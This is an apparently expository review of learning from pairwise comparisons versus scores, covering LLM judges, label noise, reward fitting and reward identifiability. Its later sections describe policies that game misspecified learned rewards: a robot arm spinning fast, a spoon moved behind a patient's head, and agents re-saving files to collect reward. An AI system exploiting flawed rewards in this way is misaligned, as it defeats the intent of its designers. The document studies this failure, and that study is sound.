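| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
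| Relevance of a search result | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Quality of an advertising tagline | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

The relevance and tagline tasks have no right answer, so their "error" means disagreement between workers. Comparing was more accurate in six of the seven tasks, but most of the gaps are small. They are also smaller than in the 2014 paper, which reported an error of 46 percent for scored distances and slightly lower error for comparisons on taglines. Comparing was faster in every task, which may be partly because the comparison version showed the questions in pairs, so workers had fewer answers to enter.

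A lower error per answer doesn't settle which format gives better estimates, because each comparison yields at most one bit. Shah and colleagues addressed this with minimax risk, the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can guarantee. Take d items, n judgements spread evenly, and Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma_c$ for scores and $\sigma_o$ for comparisons. With scores, the mean squared error per item is $d\sigma_c^2/n$. With comparisons it lies between

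$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n}, \qquad \kappa = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\right)$$

where every quality lies between −B and B. Both errors shrink in the same way as n grows, so collecting more data never changes which format is better. Only the two noise levels and the range of qualities matter. A wide range makes κ small and loosens the guarantee for comparisons, which is the saturation effect again. But the theorem can't say where the switch occurs. The upper bound is at least 400,000 times the lower one, and the 2015 paper leaves the exact boundary to later work. The practical advice in the 2014 paper is to collect a few judgements of each kind on items whose true values are known, measure the noise, and then choose.

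They also estimated the true values from five randomly chosen workers per format, repeating this 100 times for three tasks. Comparisons gave a lower squared error than scores for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and pitch (0.444 against 0.508), but a slightly higher one for spelling (0.358 against 0.350). Comparisons had a higher Kendall's tau, a measure of rank agreement that runs from −1 to 1, on all three tasks.

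The distance result favours comparisons most strongly, but this is probably due as much to averaging as to comparing. In the revised figures, individual workers' scores ordered the distances correctly 80 percent of the time, but the estimates from five workers' scores had a rank agreement of 0.085 with the truth, compared with 0.547 from comparisons. The score estimates were plain averages, which a few wild guesses in miles could have badly distorted. If that is the explanation, ranking each worker's own scores before combining them would have closed much of the gap without any new judgements.

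### Language models as judges

Language models now often grade language-model agents, which raises the same question of whether comparisons tell more than noisy scores. Yu tested this in LunarLander, where a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad. Yu took 279 checkpoints (moments within episodes) from five stages of a policy and wrote 2,046 text descriptions of what happened from those checkpoints onwards. Two judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored each description from 0 to 10 and also ranked all the descriptions from the same checkpoint. Yu checked the scores and rankings against the order given by the true reward-to-go for 6,792 pairs, counting a tie as half right.

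Flash-Lite was right on 57.1% of the pairs when it scored and 64.3% when it ranked. Flash, the stronger model, was slightly worse at scoring (55.3%) and slightly better at ranking (65.7%). When the models compared two descriptions directly, on a subset of 823 pairs, Flash-Lite was right on 65.2% and Flash on 66.0%. Comparing was 10 to 15 percentage points more accurate than scoring when the differences were clear, but every format was close to chance on near ties.

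This single-author draft, dated November 2026, uses only small control tasks, though Yu fixed the design and the statistical tests in advance. The judges' low absolute accuracy is partly due to the reward they were scored against. Both judges were essentially perfect when one lander had crashed and the other hadn't, but they agreed with the reward on only 62 to 66 percent of pairs in which one lander had come to rest and the other had run out of time. In 76 percent of those timeouts, the lander was already standing still on both legs, but the simulator withheld the landing bonus because its engines were still firing slightly, a rule the judges' instructions didn't mention.

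Much of the gap between scoring and ranking comes from ties. Flash gave a score of 9 to 731 descriptions and 0 to another 274. Half of its score-derived pairs were ties, compared with 2.7 percent of the pairs it ranked. If ties count as half right, Flash-Lite's scores must have been right on about 63 percent of the pairs they did separate, close to its 64 percent for ranking. The pairs that scores separate are probably easier, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. They still suggest that the scores' main problem was coarseness, which the Gaussian model leaves out. Averaging more scores won't separate two decks if the judge keeps giving both an 8.

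Landesberg (2026) provides independent evidence for this in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, where GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of chatbot replies both by scoring them and by comparing them. The scores ran from 0 to 100, but the model used only about 20 different values and tied 59.8 percent of the pairs. With ties counted as half right, scoring was 60.5 percent accurate and comparing was 80.6 percent accurate. Excluding each format's ties made the difference much smaller, with scoring at 75.2 percent and comparing at 81.1 percent. The scores tied 3,662 pairs for which the reference labels had a preference. Comparisons decided nearly all of these and were right 78.5 percent of the time, so the model could detect differences that its scores did not show. Comparison accuracy rose from 66.3 percent for the smallest gaps between replies to 94.1 percent for the largest,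 roughly the pattern that the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

About 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad reply, so all these accuracies are higher than they would be for replies closer in quality. And when Landesberg had judges pick the best of four replies, comparing every pair did worse than scoring after accounting for the tokens used, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a small pilot with GPT-5.

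Researchers in other fields report similar gains. In document search, ranking by pairwise comparison improved standard measures by more than 10 percent on average over scoring each document, according to *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026). *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites repeated findings that comparison works better for grading essays and other text, and describes the same coarse scores with many ties.

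*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports a contrary result from peer review. Comparisons agreed better with human scores only because they placed papers at better points on the scale. Once each method's results were recalibrated to its own base rate, the advantage disappeared, and comparisons ordered the papers no better. Recalibration takes much less work than collecting new comparisons, so it is worth trying first when comparisons do better, but it can't break ties. In Landesberg's data, recalibrating the scores raised their overall correlation with the reference labels by about 23 percent on average but made almost no difference to which reply was selected.

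Comparisons also have faults. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes them as generally more stable than scores, but notes that verdicts can depend on which item comes first and can form cycles, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. If a judge holds such a cycle consistently, no set of quality values can reproduce it, so the Bradley–Terry model is wrong for that judge. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, compared two sets of answers that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored almost equally, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, neither statistically significant. Asked to choose, the same models still named winners, and on many questions with almost no score gap the winner changed when the question was repeated. A single label from such a pair carries little information. A batch of them is useful if the training algorithm accounts for near ties producing mixed labels,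 but an algorithm that treats each label as certain will fit the noise.

### What different label errors do

Whether wrong labels do lasting damage depends on which pairs they fall on. Yu analyses this for an update that credits each action with its average comparison outcome. Write a label as c = +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If each label flips with the same probability ε, whatever the gap, the average label shrinks to (1 − 2ε)c, as the average advantage did when Plesner and colleagues inverted whole groups of test results. At ε = 0.25 the expected signal halves but a single label varies as much as before, so the learner needs about four times as many comparisons. The information calculation gives the same factor near a tie, where the information from a comparison with β = 1 drops from 0.25 to 0.0625. The grader's noise then has to exceed 2.83 before the comparison is more informative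 than the score. At a gap of 3 the information falls by a much larger factor, from 0.045 to 0.0026, because the flips spoil labels that were almost always right.

Errors near ties are much milder. If the flip probability falls as the gap widens and stays below one half, the average label still has the correct sign and grows with the gap. Clear comparisons keep nearly their full weight. Yu claims in the abstract that such noise leaves the expected update unchanged, which is too strong because the noise shrinks the contribution of close pairs. With deterministic outcomes, however, the update still favours the better action. A Bradley–Terry judge also errs this way, so it can have a substantial overall error rate without misdirecting the learner.

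Position bias means that the judge sometimes picks whichever item came first, regardless of quality. If the order of presentation is independent of the agent's actions, the bias favours each action as often as it harms it, so it adds variance without changing the direction of the expected update. It also weakens the signal somewhat, because a label that depends only on position carries no information about quality. Independence is easy to break by accident. If the software always shows the newer attempt first, the bias rewards whatever the agent has recently begun to do. Shuffling the order or asking about each pair in both orders prevents this.

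Yu then trained LunarLander agents on labels computed from the true return, with about 25 percent of the labels flipped in one of several ways. Some agents also used a critic, a model trained on the same comparisons. The critic predicts each outcome from the two states and subtracts its prediction from the actual outcome. The scores are averages over ten seeds with 95 percent intervals.

| Label errors | Without critic | With critic |
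|---|---|---|
| None | 262 ± 4 | 258 ± 12 |
| Independent flips | 70 ± 79 | 259 ± 6 |
| Near ties only | 258 ± 6 | 261 ± 8 |
| Position bias | 250 ± 12 | 263 ± 6 |
| First item chosen when unsure | 249 ± 10 | 263 ± 6 |

At the same overall error rate, independent flips ruined the agents without a critic, while the other errors did them little harm. Agents with a critic showed no visible harm even from independent flips. This may be because the critic removes the part of each label that the states already predict, leaving less scatter for the flips to add to, but the experiment doesn't isolate that explanation. Like other experiments with simulated judges, this one had no noisy grader, so the table shows only how well the agents tolerate bad labels.

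The results on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link arm, are less consistent. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. With the critic, agents reached −86 ± 3 on clean labels, −89 ± 3 with errors near ties and −101 ± 21 with independent flips. Position bias lowered the average to −142 ± 93, and choosing the first item when unsure lowered it to −177 ± 123. One failed run out of ten caused most of the first drop, and two out of ten caused most of the second. Yu predicted that the critic would keep its advantage under position bias, but none of the six tests of its advantage under correlated errors reached significance. Even when noise leaves the expected update pointing in the right direction, it can stop an agent from learning the task on some seeds.

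## Fitting step rewards to comparisons of whole trajectories

A label marks one of two decks as better but doesn't show which of the sixty or so tool calls behind them caused the difference. The standard way to get step credit from such labels is to fit a reward function. The algorithm gives every step a number, adjusts the numbers until the better deck usually has the larger sum, and then trains the agent as if the environment had supplied those numbers.

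### The procedure

Christiano and colleagues established this approach in 2017 using comparisons of short clips. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) applies the same loss to whole trajectories and still treats it as the standard framework. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) divides the procedure into four phases that repeat throughout training.

The agent first acts with its current policy, which is random at the start, and stores the resulting trajectories without rewards. The algorithm then picks pairs of stored trajectories, and a judge marks one as better or the two as equal. Christiano and colleagues also let the judge declare a pair impossible to compare, and dropped those pairs. They chose the pairs on which three reward networks disagreed most, although in some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random.

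In the third phase the algorithm fits the reward function $\hat r$. It adds up the predicted step rewards of each trajectory, takes the difference between the two sums, and passes it through the logistic function:

$$D=\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)-\sum_t \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t), \qquad \hat p=\sigma(D)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-D}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with β absorbed into the rewards. If the predicted sums for two decks are 4.2 and 3.1, then D = 1.1 and the model gives the first deck a 75 percent chance of winning. Let y be 1 if the judge preferred the first deck, 0 if the judge preferred the second and ½ for a tie. The cross-entropy loss for this pair is

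$$L=-\big[\,y\log\hat p+(1-y)\log(1-\hat p)\,\big]$$

The loss is 0.29 if the first deck won and 1.39 if it lost. Minimising the total loss over all pairs selects the rewards under which the observed labels are most probable, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out. That paper assumes that the two items in a pair have equal length, so a constant added to every step reward cancels out of D. But if one deck took 40 steps and the other 25, the constant would count 15 more times for the longer one.

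Finally, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm estimates advantages from the predicted rewards and uses them to train the policy. Christiano and colleagues first normalized the predictions to have zero mean and constant spread. They used policy-gradient methods, which cope relatively well with a changing reward function.

The phases repeat because a better policy reaches states that the earlier labels didn't cover. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start, the fitted rewards captured only part of the task. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same moves in extremely long volleys.

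### What one label does to thirty steps

The derivative of the logistic function is σ(1 − σ), so for one pair

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial D}=\hat p-y$$

D adds the reward of each step in the first deck and subtracts the reward of each step in the second. If a table stores a separate reward for each kind of step, one gradient descent update with learning rate α changes the reward of each step in the first deck by α(y − p̂) and that of each step in the second by −α(y − p̂). If p̂ = 0.75 and the first deck wins, the rewards for all thirty of its steps rise by 0.25α, including the reward for the call that set the figures in an unreadable font. If the first deck loses, all thirty rewards fall by 0.75α.

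A kind of step that appears $n_1$ times in the first deck and $n_2$ times in the second changes by

$$\alpha\,(y-\hat p)\,(n_1-n_2)$$

Steps that occur equally often in both decks cancel out. The label changes the rewards of the rest together, and only labels on other decks can separate them. Suppose the deck with the new annual report wins 70 percent of the pairs in which just one deck has it. At the start, when p̂ is ½, the reward for fetching the report rises by an average of α(0.7 − 0.5) = 0.2α per such pair. The increase shrinks as the predicted chance approaches 70 percent. If a font makes no difference to the judge and the agent picks it independently of everything else, it wins half its pairs and its reward doesn't change on average. As with scores, the fit can't separate two steps that always occur together, because every label changes both equally.

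With a neural network, the gradient with respect to its parameters θ is

$$\nabla_\theta L=(\hat p-y)\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)-\sum_t\nabla_\theta\hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)\Big]$$

The multiplier is again the same for every step. But the steps share parameters, so changing one step's reward estimate also changes the estimates for steps that the network represents similarly. The network can therefore estimate the reward of a tool call that was not in its training data, but errors also spread to similar steps.

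Return decomposition assigns credit in much the same way. A gradient update on its squared loss changes the predicted reward of every step in a trajectory by the same amount, 2α(Y − Σr̂), and again steps get different predicted rewards only because they recur in different trajectories. Comparisons are therefore no better at identifying the responsible step. However, the multipliers differ in size, since a grade of 100 typed in place of 10 makes Y − Σr̂ very large, whereas y − p̂ always lies between −1 and 1.

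That limit doesn't make wrong labels harmless. Once the model gives the better deck a 99 percent chance, a correct label moves each step by 0.01α and a wrong one moves it by 0.99α the other way, so one mistake cancels 99 correct labels. The assumption of Christiano and colleagues that the judge answers at random 10 percent of the time reduces this effect. The model's probability becomes 0.9σ(D) + 0.05, and differentiating its logarithm gives a label for the first deck a multiplier of

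$$\frac{0.9\,\sigma(D)\,(1-\sigma(D))}{0.9\,\sigma(D)+0.05}$$

When σ(D) is 0.01 and the judge still picks the first deck, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to D is 0.15 instead of 0.99. As a label becomes extremely improbable under the model, its effect on the rewards shrinks.

Giving every step an equal share of the credit can even help. On simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues found that 1,400 comparisons made from the true reward trained agents slightly better than the true reward did. They suggest that the fitted function gives positive rewards to behaviour that usually comes before high reward. A step that only prepares for success gets part of the credit from the label, so some credit arrives earlier than in the original task. The labels in that experiment were exact, so resistance to noise can't explain the gain.

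### Two choices and one bad grade

Suppose decks differ only in whether the agent adds a summary slide, worth 1 point, and whether it checks the figures, worth 2. The four possible decks have true returns of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The grader scores three of them correctly but gives the worst one, with no summary and unchecked figures, a score of 20 instead of 0.

Least squares with an intercept, which stands for the value of the rest of the deck, estimates each effect as the mean grade with the choice minus the mean grade without it:

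$$\hat r_1=\frac{1+3}{2}-\frac{20+2}{2}=-9, \qquad \hat r_2=\frac{2+3}{2}-\frac{20+1}{2}=-8$$

An agent trained on these rewards would leave out the summary and the check. If the grader had written 20,000, the estimates would be −9,999 and −9,998.

Now suppose that an independent judge compares all six pairs correctly. Subtracting the loser's choices from the winner's leaves $r_1$ twice, $r_2$ twice, $r_1+r_2$ once and $r_2-r_1$ once. The loss, with a penalty on large rewards, is

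$$2\log(1+e^{-r_1})+2\log(1+e^{-r_2})+\log(1+e^{-(r_1+r_2)})+\log(1+e^{-(r_2-r_1)})+\tfrac12(r_1^2+r_2^2)$$

It is lowest when the reward is about 0.54 for the summary and 1.06 for the check. Both rewards are positive and the check's is larger, so an agent trained on them makes the best deck.

If the comparisons come from the corrupted grades instead, the worst deck ranks first and all three of its comparisons are wrong. With those three labels reversed, the same loss has its minimum at a reward of about −0.51 for the summary and 0 for checking the figures. The agent would then avoid the summary and have no reason to check the figures. These rewards are still wrong, but replacing the grade of 20 with 20,000 would not change them, because the order of the grades stays the same.

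| Evidence | Reward for the summary | Reward for the check | Deck with the highest predicted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct scores, least squares | 1 | 2 | Both choices |
| Worst deck scored 20, least squares | −9 | −8 | Neither choice |
| Six correct independent comparisons | 0.54 | 1.06 | Both choices |
| Comparisons derived from the corrupted scores | −0.51 | 0 | No summary, checked or not |
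| Independent comparisons, the decks worth 1 and 2 reversed | 1.06 | 0.54 | Both choices |
| Independent comparisons, the best and worst decks reversed | 0 | 0.51 | Checked, with or without a summary |

The last two rows show what happens if the independent judge also makes one mistake. If the judge reverses the decks worth 1 and 2, the two rewards swap but the best deck still ranks first. If the judge reverses the best and worst decks, the summary loses all its credit and the check loses half. Even that does less damage than the bad grade, which was used in three comparisons. A judge's mistake affects only one label if the judge considers each pair separately.

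The independent comparisons work in this example because the judge did not repeat the grader's error. Scores from a second grader who scored all four decks correctly would have given the exact rewards, 1 and 2, which is more accurate than the result from the comparisons. Averaging the two graders' scores would still have given poor estimates, −4 and −3, because the worst deck would have scored 10. With a third, correct set of scores, taking the median for each deck would have removed the error entirely.

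Christiano and colleagues fitted one reward network to error-free comparisons of clips and another, by squared error, to the clips' exact total rewards. On simulated robots, with 700 labels and five runs per method, comparisons worked much better. The researchers attribute this to the rewards varying widely in size, which made the totals hard to predict. On Atari games they clipped the rewards so that the network mainly had to predict their sign, and neither method was consistently better. Differences in reward size can therefore make comparisons work better than totals even when the totals contain no noise.

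### Why the fit needs a penalty

Without the penalty, the six correct comparisons have no best fit. Rewards of 1 and 2 give a loss of 1.24, and rewards of 10 and 20 give about 0.00014. Scaling up the rewards by the same factor always lowers the loss, because it raises the predicted probability of each winner. Gradient descent would keep increasing the rewards for as long as it ran. This happens whenever some set of rewards reproduces every label.

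The comparisons from the corrupted scores don't have this problem, because they contradict each other. They rank the deck with both choices above the one with only the summary, which requires a positive reward for the check. But they also rank the deck with neither choice above the one with only the check, which requires a negative reward. The unpenalised fit therefore settles at finite values, −1.10 and 0.

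The penalty ½(r₁² + r₂²) discourages very large rewards. It corresponds to a prior in which each reward follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Novoseller and colleagues use this kind of prior in one version of their method. The size of the fitted rewards depends on both the labels and the penalty. With a penalty one-tenth as strong, the same six labels give rewards of about 1.58 and 3.00. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, so the overall size matters little here.

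The ratio between the rewards matters, but the fitted ratio is close to the true value of 2 only by coincidence. If checking the figures were worth 5 points, the four decks would have the same order, so the labels and the fitted rewards of 0.54 and 1.06 would not change. Repeated labels from a judge who sometimes errs would provide more information, because how often a deck wins depends on the size of the reward gap. Other sets of rewards can fit the same labels equally well, in which case a prior is needed to choose between them.

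Neural networks have enough parameters to fit almost any set of labels, so they need regularisation even when the labels conflict. Christiano and colleagues penalised large network weights and held out about 37 percent of the comparisons for each network. They adjusted the penalty until the held-out loss was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. They also averaged the predictions of several networks, each fitted to a different resample of the labels.

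### Keeping track of uncertainty

A fitted reward of 0.54 may rest on a thousand labels or on six, and you can't tell which from the estimate alone. Dueling Posterior Sampling, the algorithm of Novoseller and colleagues, therefore keeps a posterior distribution over the step rewards, which describes how plausible each possible value is given the labels so far. It represents each trajectory as a list of how many times it visits each combination of state and action. For pair i of trajectories, let $x_i$ be the second trajectory's counts minus the first's, and let $y_i$ be +½ if the second wins and −½ if it loses.

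The version that Novoseller and colleagues analyse mathematically replaces the logistic curve with a straight line, so that the second trajectory wins with probability $\tfrac12+r^\top x_i$. The best estimate of the rewards then comes from ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty of strength λ:

$$M=\lambda I+\sum_i x_ix_i^\top, \qquad \hat r=M^{-1}\sum_i y_ix_i$$

In the example with the summary and the check, the six correct comparisons and λ = 1 give M = 5I and estimated rewards of 0.2 and 0.4. Comparisons derived from the corrupted scores give −0.2 and 0, much the same pattern as the logistic fit. The linear fit also predicts that the best deck beats the worst with probability 0.5 + 0.6, or 110 percent, which is impossible. Novoseller and colleagues avoid this in their analysis by assuming that the true rewards are small enough to keep all probabilities between 0 and 1.

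The algorithm then draws two sets of rewards from a normal distribution with mean $\hat r$ and covariance proportional to $M^{-1}$. It also draws two models of how the environment responds to actions. It pairs each set of rewards with one model and computes the optimal policy for each pair. It runs each policy once, obtains a preference between the two trajectories, and uses that preference to update the posterior.

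This sampling helps with steps that usually occur together. If the logo and the colours have always appeared in the same decks, the labels provide no information about the difference between their rewards, so M has only the value λ in that direction and the posterior stays wide. Some draws give the logo a high reward and the colours a negative one, so the agent tries the logo without the colours, and the next label helps separate their rewards. The standard procedure doesn't do this by itself, although choosing pairs on which several networks disagree serves a similar purpose among trajectories the agent has already produced.

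Learning only from differences has a cost. If both policies produce the same trajectory, $x_i$ is zero and the label teaches the algorithm nothing, however bad that trajectory was. A score would still have been informative. In a deterministic environment this happens more and more often as both policies approach the best one, and it prevented Novoseller and colleagues from using a common proof technique for learning from scores. They instead measured how much each pair of attempts reveals about which policy is best. With S states, A actions and T steps of experience, they proved that the expected total shortfall against the best policy eventually grows no faster than

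$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A}$$

Quadrupling the amount of experience therefore at least halves the bound on the average shortfall per step. This result holds with high probability in the long run for the linear model, but it doesn't cover the logistic model.

Novoseller and colleagues tested the method in three small environments, with 100 runs of each algorithm. In RiverSwim, which has six states and two actions, the best policy always takes the same action to reach a large reward, but a small reward that is easier to find draws the agent towards the other action. The second environment was a set of random problems with ten states and five actions. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to escape a valley, which can take up to 500 steps. A simulated judge compared trajectories by their true total rewards under five noise settings. Four used logistic noise, ranging from almost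 none to β = 0.1 (0.01 in Mountain Car), and the fifth used linear noise and was noisier.

Dueling Posterior Sampling clearly outperformed an earlier preference-based method. It was competitive with a similar algorithm that received the true reward at every step, which Novoseller and colleagues treat as an upper bound. Linear regression, Gaussian-process regression and a Gaussian-process model of preferences all worked for assigning credit. In RiverSwim, most of them did better with slightly noisy labels than with nearly perfect ones, because the noise helped the agent leave the easy reward. The algorithm that received true rewards never had to learn from a noisy final score, so these tests show only how well the method tolerates noisy comparisons.

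### Rating trajectories like chess players

Each trajectory can also receive a rating of its own, which the algorithm afterwards divides among the steps. Ju, Hei and colleagues (2024), in *ELO-Rated Sequence Rewards*, treat a comparison of two trajectories as a game between two players. If trajectory A has rating $U_A$ and trajectory B has rating $U_B$, A's expected result and new rating are

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(U_B-U_A)/\eta}}, \qquad U_A'=U_A+K(S_A-E_A)$$

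where $S_A$ is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, η sets the scale of the ratings, and K sets the size of each change. With the usual chess scale of η = 400 and the ratio K = 0.04η that Ju and colleagues use, a win between equally rated trajectories is worth 8 points.

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with powers of 10 instead of e. Differentiating the log-probability of the result with respect to $U_A$ gives $(S_A-E_A)$ times a constant, so an Elo update is a gradient step on the preference loss. The new part is how the change reaches the steps. Ju and colleagues divide it equally among the $k_A$ steps of the trajectory and update a network's long-term value for each one:

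$$\hat G'(s_t,a_t)=\hat G(s_t,a_t)+\frac{K(S_A-E_A)}{k_A}$$

The preference loss gives every step the full multiplier regardless of trajectory length, so one label changes the summed reward of a long trajectory more than that of a short one. Dividing by the length prevents this. If the winning game lasted 2,000 steps, each step then gains 0.004 points. But a step that occurs once in each of two trajectories no longer cancels out when their lengths differ. If a 1,000-step game beats a 4,000-step one, the shared step gains 0.008 points from the first game and loses 0.002 from the second.

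The appendix derives the equal shares from the assumption that errors in the steps' values are independent and all follow the same logistic distribution. Under that assumption, equal shares are the most probable way to divide the change. They don't reflect evidence about which step was responsible. Here too, the method can distinguish steps only when they recur in different trajectories.

The derivation also leaves a gap because the appendix treats the next step's long-term value as fixed. Ju and colleagues define a step's reward as its long-term value minus γ times that of the next step, so if every value in the trajectory rises by the same amount, most of the change cancels out of the rewards. With their discount factor of 0.99 and 2,000 steps, the sum of the rewards rises by only about 1 percent of the intended amount.

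Ju and colleagues tested the method on four Atari games with up to 5,000 steps per episode. They report that it generally learned from fewer episodes than the other algorithms and ended with better policies. They present these results as learning curves with 95 percent confidence bands, without a table of final scores. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method, learned little from a single reward at the end of an episode but learned effective policies from the Elo-based rewards. They attribute this success to ratings exaggerating the gaps between trajectories. The results depended heavily on η. In Pong, only values from 0.005 to 0.05, before scaling by the average episode length, worked acceptably. Larger values made training collapse, although Ju and colleagues had expected them to make it steadier.

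A program, not a person, computed every label from the exact score and the length of the game. In Pong, the game with the higher score won. If the scores were equal, the longer game won, unless both games were victories, which counted as a draw. In Space Invaders, the longer game won and the score only broke ties. In BeamRider, the program compared games by the sum of the score and the number of steps. A method that learns from the score alone has no information about length, so part of the advantage may come from these rules rather than from the ratings.

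In the appendices, Ju and colleagues trained Pong agents under five definitions of a better game, including one that favoured quick victories and one that ended the game when the agent fell five points behind. Only the rule that favoured the longer of two games with equal scores clearly produced the intended behaviour. They cite experts' mistakes as a reason preference-based training is unstable, and their model of a trajectory's reward includes a random fluctuation. But they don't add noise to the returns or flip labels in any experiment, and they leave ambiguous preferences to future work.

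## What the comparisons leave undetermined, and what can fill the gap

Even unlimited labels on the same trajectories may not determine which step rewards are right, because two different sets of step rewards can give every pair of those trajectories the same difference in total reward. Some of these ambiguities never affect what the agent does, but others make it choose very poor actions once it leaves the trajectories that the judge compared.

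### Three changes that no label reveals

A constant added to every step reward, say 0.5, cancels out when the decks have equal length. This is harmless while episode length is fixed, because every policy gains the same total. But if the agent decides when to stop, the constant can change its behavior. Suppose re-saving the file is a wasted step with a true reward of −0.1. Its shifted reward is +0.4, so the agent can keep re-saving to collect more reward instead of finishing. A negative constant makes the agent stop too early.

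Reward can also move from one step to another. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replace each reward with

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where s′ is the state after the action. With γ = 1, the potential of every intermediate state enters the total once with a plus and once with a minus. The total therefore changes only by the potential of the last state minus that of the first. If all trajectories start in one state and end in another, this amount is the same for all of them and cancels out of every comparison. In this example, a deck takes three steps and the potentials of its four states are 0, 5, 1 and 0:

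| Step | True reward | Change in potential | Shifted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 2 | +5 | 7 |
| Draft | 1 | −4 | −3 |
| Polish | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Anyone who read the shifted rewards as credit would blame the draft, but an agent that computes advantages would not, because the shift lowers the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s) and leaves the differences between actions unchanged. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that such shifts preserve the optimal policies. The added constant is a special case in which the potential is −0.5 times the number of steps remaining. The guarantee depends on how episodes end. If the agent can stop after handing in its research notes, which never happened in the data, it collects 7 points under the shifted rewards and only 6 for a finished deck.

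The logo and the colours are a third case. If they always occur together and are worth 2 points in total, rewards of 1 and 1 fit the labels as well as 5 and −3. The split doesn't matter until the agent can do one without the other. With rewards of 5 and −3, it will then download the logo and leave out the colours, because that scores 5 instead of 2. Reinforcement learning makes such errors more dangerous because it searches for whatever scores highest, and combinations that the data don't cover score very high when their rewards are overestimated.

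Causal confusion occurs when a model learns to depend on accidental correlations in its training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion when it happens in a fitted reward. It cites the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right and agents could mistake running right for the goal. Those agents were trained on the game's own reward, so this kind of mistake can happen without learning from preferences.

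### What unlimited labels would settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much ambiguity remains with infinite data. If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly and compares all possible complete trajectories, the labels determine the reward function except for the reward of transitions that the agent can never reach and a potential-based shift. The shift's potential must be the same in every starting state and zero in every terminal state.

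Exact scores for the same trajectories leave the reward almost as ambiguous as comparisons do. Scores only add the requirement that the potential be zero in the starting states, so comparisons lose just a constant offset in the returns. The ambiguity therefore comes mainly from judging whole trajectories. The ambiguity between the logo and the colours comes from poor coverage instead, and it disappears in this setting if the agent can separate them, since the data then include decks with only one of the two.

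A judge who never errs leaves more undetermined than one who errs in the Bradley–Terry way, because error-free labels give only the order of the trajectories. Decks worth 0, 1 and 3 have the same order as decks worth 0, 2 and 3, but a gamble with equal chances of the worst and the best deck averages 1.5, which is better than the middle deck in the first case and worse in the second. Order alone is therefore not enough to find the best policy when outcomes depend on chance. A Bradley–Terry judge's error rates also show how large the gaps in value between trajectories are, though Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and fails for many other kinds.

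If an agent stays in the environment where it learned, the ambiguity that remains under Bradley–Terry labels doesn't change the optimal policy. This isn't guaranteed if the agent moves to an environment with very different reachable states, where its rewards depend mostly on how the learning algorithm generalises.

### Accurate rewards, bad policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed how much it matters that real data are finite in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used three simulated robot tasks, which were moving the tip of an arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. To get trajectories of varying quality, they took a policy trained on the true reward and mixed in random actions at different rates. A program then used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of trajectories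 without error. They fitted a neural network to these labels with the standard preference loss, trained a policy on the learned reward, and averaged the results over three seeds.

| Task | Accuracy of the fitted reward on new pairs | Success of policy trained on it | Success of policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
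| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reinforcement learning algorithm optimized the fitted reward successfully. In Reacher, that reward gave the bad policy 45.0 points and the good one 3.4. The arm had learned to fold up and spin very fast because high speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data. In the feeding task's training data, the spoon had nearly always approached from the front of the face. The network learned to reward a smaller signed distance to the mouth, so moving the spoon behind the patient's head scored even higher than feeding.

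Non-uniqueness is only part of the problem here, because the labels did contain some evidence against the fitted rewards. Those rewards misranked between 2 and 7 percent of the pairs, while the true reward would have ranked every pair correctly. But this evidence was limited. 324 trajectories can form exactly 52,326 pairs, which suggests that the labels cover far less variety of behaviour than their count implies. Exact scores for the same trajectories would have contained the same correlations.

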